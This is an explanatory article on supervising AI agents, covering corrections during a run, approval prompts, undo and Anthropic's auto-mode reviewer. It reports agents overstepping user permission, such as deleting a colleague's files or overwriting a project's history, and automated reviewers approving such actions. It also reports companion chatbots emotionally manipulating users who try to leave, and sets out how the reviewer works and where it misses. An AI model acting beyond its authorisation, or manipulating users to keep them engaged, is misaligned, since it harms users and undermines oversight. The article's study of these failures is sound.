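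This rule can keep too much. The draft plan may still contain "indoor", and the agent has to notice that itself because the search for conflicts skips drafts. The rule can also discard too much. If Marta had written after the agent booked a caterer who also does barbecues, the algorithm would have cancelled the booking only because it came after the proposal. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their rule picks the most efficient point to return to, but the proof covers only returning to a point in the run, not keeping some of the later actions.

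They compared the algorithm with other responses in the same DeepSeek-V3 tests that showed the cost of irreversible tools. These comprised 1,008 runs on StreamBench, their own set of three simulated tasks. The table gives average quality scores out of 5, and leaves out two further methods that scored between the Absorber and carrying on:

| Response to the message | Quality | Earlier steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
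|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: the agent knew from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Carry on with the message added | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the Absorber, and the difference in quality between the two could easily be chance. But the Absorber shortened the average run only from 30.2 steps to 27.6, and it used more tokens than a restart.

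Going back helped when the user imposed a limit, such as a maximum budget, because the agent had already broken it. In those cases the Absorber scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for simply carrying on. When the user added a requirement, such as inviting another department, the two scored about the same, with 3.60 for the Absorber and 3.63 for carrying on.

The results also depended on the model. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48 and ignoring the message 2.08. Saving the work doesn't help much if the agent can't plan sensibly from a partly finished task.

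StreamBench also gives the Absorber unusually favourable conditions. The message always arrived right after the first action with a lasting effect outside the agent and contradicted that action, so the agent usually had only one action to correct. The tools were simulated, and Zhai and colleagues had labelled each one's reversibility by hand, whereas Waghmare and Sufi found that real tools come without reliable labels.

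### When starting again is better

Keeping all the work can be worse than throwing it away. In *GitHarness*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied users who, over seven messages, change their requirements after seeing each result. These changes are easier to handle than a correction during a run, because the agent finishes each piece of work before the next message arrives.

The GitHarness system saves a version of the requirements and the work after each successful round. When a new message arrives, a model works out the user's full, updated requirements and picks an earlier version still compatible with them. The agent then starts a new branch from that version and changes only what it needs to. If no version is usable, the agent starts from scratch.

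The table gives scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model than the one in StreamBench, in one of the three agent frameworks they tried:

| Task | Carry on with the full history | Restart | GitHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75 | 76 | 94 |
| Database queries | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Web research questions | 37 | 45 | 58 |
| Software repair | 67 | 68 | 74 |
| Research reports | 47.6 | 46.8 | 50.0 |

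Across all three frameworks, restarting beat carrying on in 11 of 15 comparisons with this model, though often by only about a point. This is probably because requirements the user has dropped, and results based on them, stay in the conversation and keep influencing the agent. The larger gains from GitHarness suggest that much of the earlier work was worth keeping once the agent had left the obsolete parts behind.

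GitHub similarly advises developers to steer the agent for corrections, but to stop the run and start fresh for a significant change of direction. It also warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. Sometimes the agent's work isn't worth saving. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes a user who asked for an update to a README file, the introductory notes to a project. The agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

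Users can tell the agent whether to continue or start over. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends writing "no need to restart" in a correction, because an unsure agent may discard finished work.

A user can also choose the point to return to. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a participant who was building a web application with VibeTrace, a tool that displays an agent's run as a series of connected steps. The agent had agreed on the features with him, but then picked colours and a visual style without asking. He created a new branch from just before the agent started building, which kept the discussion of features and dropped the design. He then told the agent to settle the style with him first. The agent asked several questions, and the result suited him better.

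This is one person's experience, but he had an advantage over an automatic rule because he knew which decisions he wanted to keep. The same method would recover Marta's search results and draft budget, though her manager would still have the proposal for an indoor dinner.

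## Can people follow a running agent well enough to step in?

Marta could rescue her trip only because she suspected that the agent was booking the wrong week. If she hadn't, she wouldn't have typed a correction or pressed the stop button, however well those controls worked.

To catch a mistake before it happens, she needs to see what the agent will do next, what it will do it to, how much that will affect and how long she has to object. For her email agent, a display of pending actions might look like this:

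| Next step | Target | Scope | Time left to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete messages | Junk in the inbox | 300 messages, one with an invoice attached | 20 minutes |
| Send replies | Clients who wrote last week | 12 messages to 9 people | 30 minutes after Marta opens this list |

Leaving out any of these columns can hide a serious mistake. "Delete storage volume" might have looked routine to Jer Crane at PocketOS unless the display also showed that the volume held live data and its backups. He would also have had time to read this only if something delayed the deletion. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier research system, CowPilot, that builds buffer periods into a run so that users can step in.

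### What a scrolling log leaves out

Many agents show a log of their steps instead. A log mostly covers what has already happened, and it often shows trivial steps as prominently as dangerous ones. It is also far too long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent also wrote an average of 2,400 words per prompt, which would take most people about ten minutes to read.

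In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try to follow what one was doing. Each participant used either Manus, a general-purpose agent, or OpenAI's Operator. They spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, drawn from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. Those who wanted to follow Manus's log had trouble picking out the important steps because the text was all formatted the same way and moved too fast. One participant called the log "non-stop spewing", and another couldn't tell whether entries such as "clicking element" were jargon or a sign of a fault.

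Operator, by contrast, often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their own security settings or themselves. One participant wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". Manus accepted new messages during a run, but some people didn't notice this or feared that a message would make the agent lose its progress.

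Participants still rated the agents' usability as good to excellent on most of the tasks. These ratings are poor evidence that participants could have stepped in, because someone who gets nice slides has no reason to mind an unreadable log.

A log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm run three web tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent designed for human supervision. When one participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. On a harder task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer.

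A second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of what the task required. A final study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. The results are tentative because each study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that it is better to show the target and scope of an action than to explain how the agent got there.

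### How often users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on what people do outside the laboratory. In these data, a turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
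| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it because Anthropic measured the two rates separately. The people who approve everything may not be the people who interrupt more. Some experienced users may watch closely while others look away.

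People also often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. They are an unusual group, too, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day or more.

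The 9% interruption rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent went wrong and nobody stopped it. The rate would be excellent if only 9% of turns needed interrupting, but poor if 30% did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and many of these probably contain nothing to object to, so that figure isn't alarming in itself. The longest turns are more worrying. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

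Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The intervention rate can depend on how much help the agent needs, so it isn't strong evidence of how well people are supervising.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. People therefore seem to be less involved in the tasks that are hardest to follow. Many businesses avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

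### Confident and wrong

Researchers can plant errors in an agent's work and count how many go unnoticed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two its code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

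Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured supervision by counting clicks and messages could easily rate its most careful users as the least attentive.

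Novice programmers caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. So Anthropic's experienced users may have learned when an agent tends to get stuck without getting any better at spotting plausible mistakes.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only until the next success. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, so the drop may be due to chance.

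The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an older form of this problem the "ironies of automation". As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. One person they interviewed before the experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The experiment was too short to measure any such decline, but it suggests that a more reliable agent could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, since people would have fewer failures to keep them alert.

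Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some professional developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, the same shortcut that failed in the experiment. They also set limits before a run and plan the work with the agent, which may well be more effective than trying to catch every mistake later. Marta's task is harder than that of Dissanayake's participants, who examined finished code at their own pace, because she has to notice the mistake while the agent is still working.

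### Watching the agent and missing the page

Some websites use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, Operator, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent, which they could pause, allow to continue or skip if they disagreed.

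People usually did better when supervising an agent than when working alone. With the ticked box, for example, 80% avoided the trap when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their own figures, results improved in ten, stayed the same in four and got worse in two.

Operator, rather than the people supervising it, may account for much of the success in avoiding dark patterns. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised it, they avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time and the other five between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the pattern.

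Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. The difference is small, but the interviews help explain it. Four people said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and another said "I did not even see other ones". Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live view, often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page.

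Participants felt less in control too, especially when Operator picked one of several reasonable products without asking. People have little reason to feel a sense of agency, the psychological term for feeling that you cause what happens, when they see a choice only after the agent has made it. The recordings probably reduced participants' feeling of control further, because they could stop the agent but couldn't redirect it or take over.

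### Displays for people with other work to do

Most people won't watch an agent for an hour, so they need a signal they can take in at a glance. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal on 30 people, who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' marks into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to make two mistakes in each column of 16 marks. Participants gained 3 points for each correct mark and lost 12 for each wrong one.

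Sidekick is a small window that stays on top of the user's other work. It shows a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour that changes from green to red as the agent's actions keep failing. It pauses the agent when the colour reaches red. When the user returns to the agent's task, Sidekick replays what happened with a spoken summary.

| Display | Average errors left | Total score |
|---|---|---|
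| Chat only | 2.51 | 148.3 |
| Chat and a small window with text summaries | 2.32 | 138.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 162.6 |

Participants left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat alone, and they didn't check on the agent more often or do worse at arithmetic. The difference in total score between Sidekick and chat could be due to chance. Some people found the amount of information distracting.

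The text window had two problems that designers should know about. Its colour never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". People who were busy calculating sometimes didn't read the text at all.

It is less clear which part of Sidekick helped. The colour changes only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two scattered mistakes in a column probably wouldn't trigger a change. The replay may account for much of the benefit, although 21 participants praised the colours.

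*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user who returns to a task for a few seconds should see its current state, what they can do about it and whether the agent needs anything, without having to read back through the conversation. If the agent can't establish the current state, the display should make that clear. This would have helped the Operator users who didn't know that the agent had frozen.

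Jin and colleagues' prototype, Orvlet, reduces each task to a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. A question from the agent stays until the user reads or dismisses it. They haven't tested the idea on users, and their examples are playing music, showing clocks and comparing share prices, where missing something would do little harm. A fading label would be a poor way to announce a payment due in two minutes, and they accept that urgent decisions need stronger signals.

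### When the agent stops to ask

Users don't have to spot every problem themselves if the agent pauses at the right moments. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may be asking some unnecessary questions and may not be stopping at the right moments.

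Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae for blind and low-vision people, who can't follow an agent's clicks on the screen. Morae pauses when the user has a choice to make. In their preliminary study, one participant asked an ordinary agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others, whereas Morae would stop and list them.

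Ten blind and low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, an open-source agent, on shopping, calendar and document tasks:

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 56 | 87 | 129 |

Participants also felt more in control with Morae, and all ten preferred it despite the extra time. One was happy to let the agent work alone more often and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

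In a separate test, about four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary, and it missed three in ten of the points where it should have stopped. Newer models would probably do better, but a user who relies entirely on the agent to ask gets no warning when it fails to stop, so the display of pending actions is still needed.

Marta can't see her agent's clicks either while she is at lunch, so she too needs it to stop and ask. But if it stops all work at the first question, she may come back to find almost nothing done. When the agent isn't sure whether the supplier's invoice is junk, it should set that message aside for her and carry on archiving the newsletters.

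## Should an agent ask before acting or let the user undo afterwards?

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will still delete the supplier's invoice if it mistakes it for obvious junk. Marta's firm could make the agent ask before every deletion, but she might face 300 approval prompts. It could let the agent delete the messages and give her time to restore them, which works only if she notices the mistake. Or it could have a second AI model approve or block each deletion, though that model may lack information about which messages she cares about.

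### The case against warnings

In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, David Platt complained in 2005 that designers had used confirmation boxes so often that nobody paid attention to them, even when the warning mattered. Two years later, interface designer Aza Raskin explained why in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. Someone who has answered "Are you sure you want to quit?" many times closes the window and clicks "Okay" in a single movement, before thinking about the question.

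Raskin thought that more prominent warnings would only make people click faster. He argued that when the game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, they concentrated on the typing rather than on whether they wanted to lose the character. He recommended carrying out the action at once and offering undo, as Gmail did with deleted messages.

Raskin gave examples but no experimental evidence, and his readers pointed out gaps. One said that people who use email for urgent business would resent any delay added so that sending could be undone. Another had just deleted a phone contact by scrolling one option too far, with no warning or undo, and thought even a warning would have been better than nothing. Raskin's users also pressed the key themselves and usually realised their mistake within a second or so, whereas Marta might not notice for a week that the invoice is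 missing.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a rule for when a program should ask before acting. He described LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, LookOut would do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to check.

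The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *w* be the probability that the user wants the action, *B* the benefit of doing it if they do, and *C* the harm of doing it if they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing when *wB* is greater than (1 − *w*)*C*, which means when

*w* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

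If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 90%. Horvitz noted that this threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and needs the help more.

Asking is usually best at intermediate probabilities. Suppose the outcomes have these values, which are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

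| Program's choice | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if *w* is below 37.5%, ask if it is between 37.5% and 87.5%, and act if it is higher. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds, and a question went away if they ignored it.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the worst it usually did was open a calendar that nobody needed. The rule also works for more harmful mistakes, but how much asking helps depends on whether the user reads the question. The 0.7 in the table assumes that Marta will refuse an action she doesn't want, and if she clicks "yes" out of habit, asking is hardly better than acting without asking.

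### What asking and undoing cost

A simple comparison can take careless answers into account. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unwanted and *L* the loss if it stands. Asking costs *c* in time and attention, and the user catches a share *d* of the unwanted actions. If the agent acts first, undo works in time with probability *q* and costs *u*. The expected costs per action are:

```
Ask first:             c + p(1 - d)L
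Act and allow undo:    p[qu + (1 - q)L]
```

Here is the comparison for an edit to a shared document and a payment that nobody can recall, again with invented numbers:

| | Edit | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is unwanted (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if it stands (*L*) | $50 | $2,000 |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Share the user catches (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that undo works in time (*q*) | 95% | 0% |
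| Cost of undoing (*u*) | $1 | Not applicable |
| **Expected cost of asking first** | **$0.70** | **$20.20** |
| **Expected cost of acting first** | **$0.07** | **$40.00** |

For the edit, undo has a tenth of the expected loss of asking, while for the payment, asking halves the expected loss. In general, asking has the lower expected loss when *c* is less than *p*[(*d* − *q*)*L* + *qu*]. If undoing is easy, the choice depends mostly on whether the user is more likely to catch a mistake beforehand (*d*) or to notice and reverse it afterwards (*q*).

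The formulas treat each action separately, but every prompt about a harmless edit may make Marta less careful with the next payment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe, because the reviewer tires and starts to approve everything. The result comes from a model, not a study of people. If it is right, a needless prompt costs well over 20 cents.

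### How people answer approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so users could read every prompt carefully and still approve nearly all of them. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may be reading plans more closely, as Anthropic suggests, but plans may also contain more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the user only has to choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change.

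Many users had already stopped seeing some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

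*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. But the reviewers may also have learned which agents to trust, and approval rates don't show how many bad changes the reviewers let through.

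### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

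Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which the company calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The results overlapped as follows:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the decline, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful than the rest. But even 17% is very low, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the failure.

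People would probably do better at their own work than they did in this test, because a bad command in the test environment couldn't destroy anything they cared about. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which is the kind auto mode is designed to catch. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because the agent it sells can do more work if it doesn't have to wait for approval. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

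Still, the gap is so large that these limits are unlikely to reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands. Asking can be worthwhile even when users miss most mistakes. In the invented payment example, a user who catches only 13.6% of them lowers the expected cost from $40 to $34.76, including 20 cents for the prompt. For the edit, acting first has an expected cost of only seven cents, so the prompt would cost more than it could save.

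Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. Its latest models also resisted almost all of them without auto mode, so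 little of that result is due to the reviewer. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any reviewer could catch an agent installing an innocent-looking package that steals data.

### How the automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, the program first applies the user's rules about what to allow or forbid. It then allows read-only actions, as well as most edits inside the project folder. A separate AI model, the reviewer, checks nearly every other action before it runs.

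Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a reviewer that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the reviewer reasons through the case before making a final decision. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, which protects it from instructions hidden in them.

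When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

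An independent test found that this weakness is widespread. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests often didn't specify what the agent was allowed to touch. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it also deleted a colleague's.

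During these runs, the automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that it broke. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
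|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also behaved better when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed a forbidden action. A stronger reviewing model did not make up for leaving the limits unstated. Codex and Qwen Code did no better with one, and Claude Code improved only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the program treats as a block.

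Some mistakes remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. It usually noted in its explanations that the action was reversible or small. That may justify approving a stray edit, but not deleting a colleague's files.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because a command that would wipe a server looks dangerous, while deleting the wrong person's files looks just like deleting the right person's. The test also used deliberately ambiguous requests and took the added limits from its own answer key. Real users would probably state their limits less completely. The difference in catch rates still matters a lot for the choice of policy. In the invented payment example, a reviewer that caught 89% of unwanted payments would cut the expected loss from $40 to $4.40. One that caught only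 7%, as Codex's did with forbidden actions, would cut it to $37.20.

Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions. Unlike any reviewer, Marta would know what she meant, but that helps only if the prompt shows her whose files the agent is about to delete.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview for Team customers on 24 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the feature became available to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August, the company began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans.

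The default now applies on every plan in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The change came with version 2.1.283, which was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law and runs started by another program still start with manual approval. In runs started by another program, the agent can't perform an action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Users can switch modes at any time, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

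On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team customers. The change extends auto mode to people who don't write code and whose agents' actions are often harder to undo, but the published evidence covers only Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

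### Purchases, messages and deletions in other agents

Other agents differ in what they ask the user to approve and how much they explain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe several approaches:

| Agent | How it asks |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Actions, Manus | By default, asks whether to allow the action, with almost no detail |
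| Devin | Asks the user to approve a plan instead of each step |
| Gemini CLI | Shows the command and explains why it may be risky |
| Copilot CLI, Codex | Let the user approve one action or give broader permission for the session |

A prompt with no detail is a particularly bad way to confirm a purchase, because the user can't see the price, the seller or whether the shop accepts returns. Approving a plan works better if the plan includes a spending limit, but the price may change before the agent pays. Permission for a whole session is riskier still, since approving one small order could also approve a much larger one. In Claude Code, the maker of a tool can mark it as needing a person's answer even in auto mode, and a payment tool is an obvious candidate.

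Auto mode's reviewer is supposed to block messages containing sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised for that recipient. It would probably catch an email that sent one client another client's accounts. It is less likely to catch Marta's agent accepting a meeting on the wrong day, because the message doesn't look dangerous.

Whether the agent may delete something depends partly on who made it. The reviewer normally blocks the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it created in the same session. This is sensible because users are much less likely to miss something the agent just made.

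An agent could also ask only before actions that can't be exactly reversed. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to 1,209 recorded runs from two sets of test tasks. Agents would have asked 1,904 times under this policy, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before anything that changes data. The policy didn't reduce the number of prompts, probably because few of the changes in these tasks could be exactly reversed. For agents to ask less often under this policy, designers first have to make more actions reversible.

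### Does automatic review take the decision away from the user?

The objection to automatic review is that a model following the company's rules makes the decision, while the user has to live with the result. The reply is that users who approved commands out of habit had already stopped making the decision. A person who approves a dangerous command without reading it isn't exercising control.

This reply is convincing for routine commands, but it goes too far as a general defence. Designers helped create the habit by asking about everything, and they could instead ask fewer, better questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a wish to let the system decide in future, because they may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do make decisions when the question is worth their time.

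Besides taking away approval prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic, although the agent still asks when the user's request clearly depends on an answer. Users often learn from clarifying questions that the agent has misunderstood them, and no reviewer can supply a preference that the user never stated.

Users can keep some control by setting limits. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning don't upload code to the shared project, the reviewer blocks any attempt until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban can disappear when the software condenses a long session, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to add a "deny" rule, which applies in every mode, to their settings.

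An operator that keeps approval prompts should check that people still read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many the user catches. Marta's firm could occasionally add a harmless fake reply to the ones waiting for her approval. If she approved it, the firm would know the prompts weren't protecting her clients, and could have the agent save drafts for her to send instead.

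## Can the user walk away from the agent?

Approval prompts and deny rules protect Marta only while she is using the agent. Sooner or later she will want to leave, whether for the evening, halfway through a purchase or for good. The best evidence on how software responds when people try to leave comes from companion chatbots.

### Saying goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or romantic partner. Many make money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so they usually earn more when people stay longer. Users can leave by closing the app, but many say goodbye first. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. An app therefore often gets a signal that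 a user is about to leave, especially after a long conversation.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and checked each reply for emotional manipulation:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
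| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

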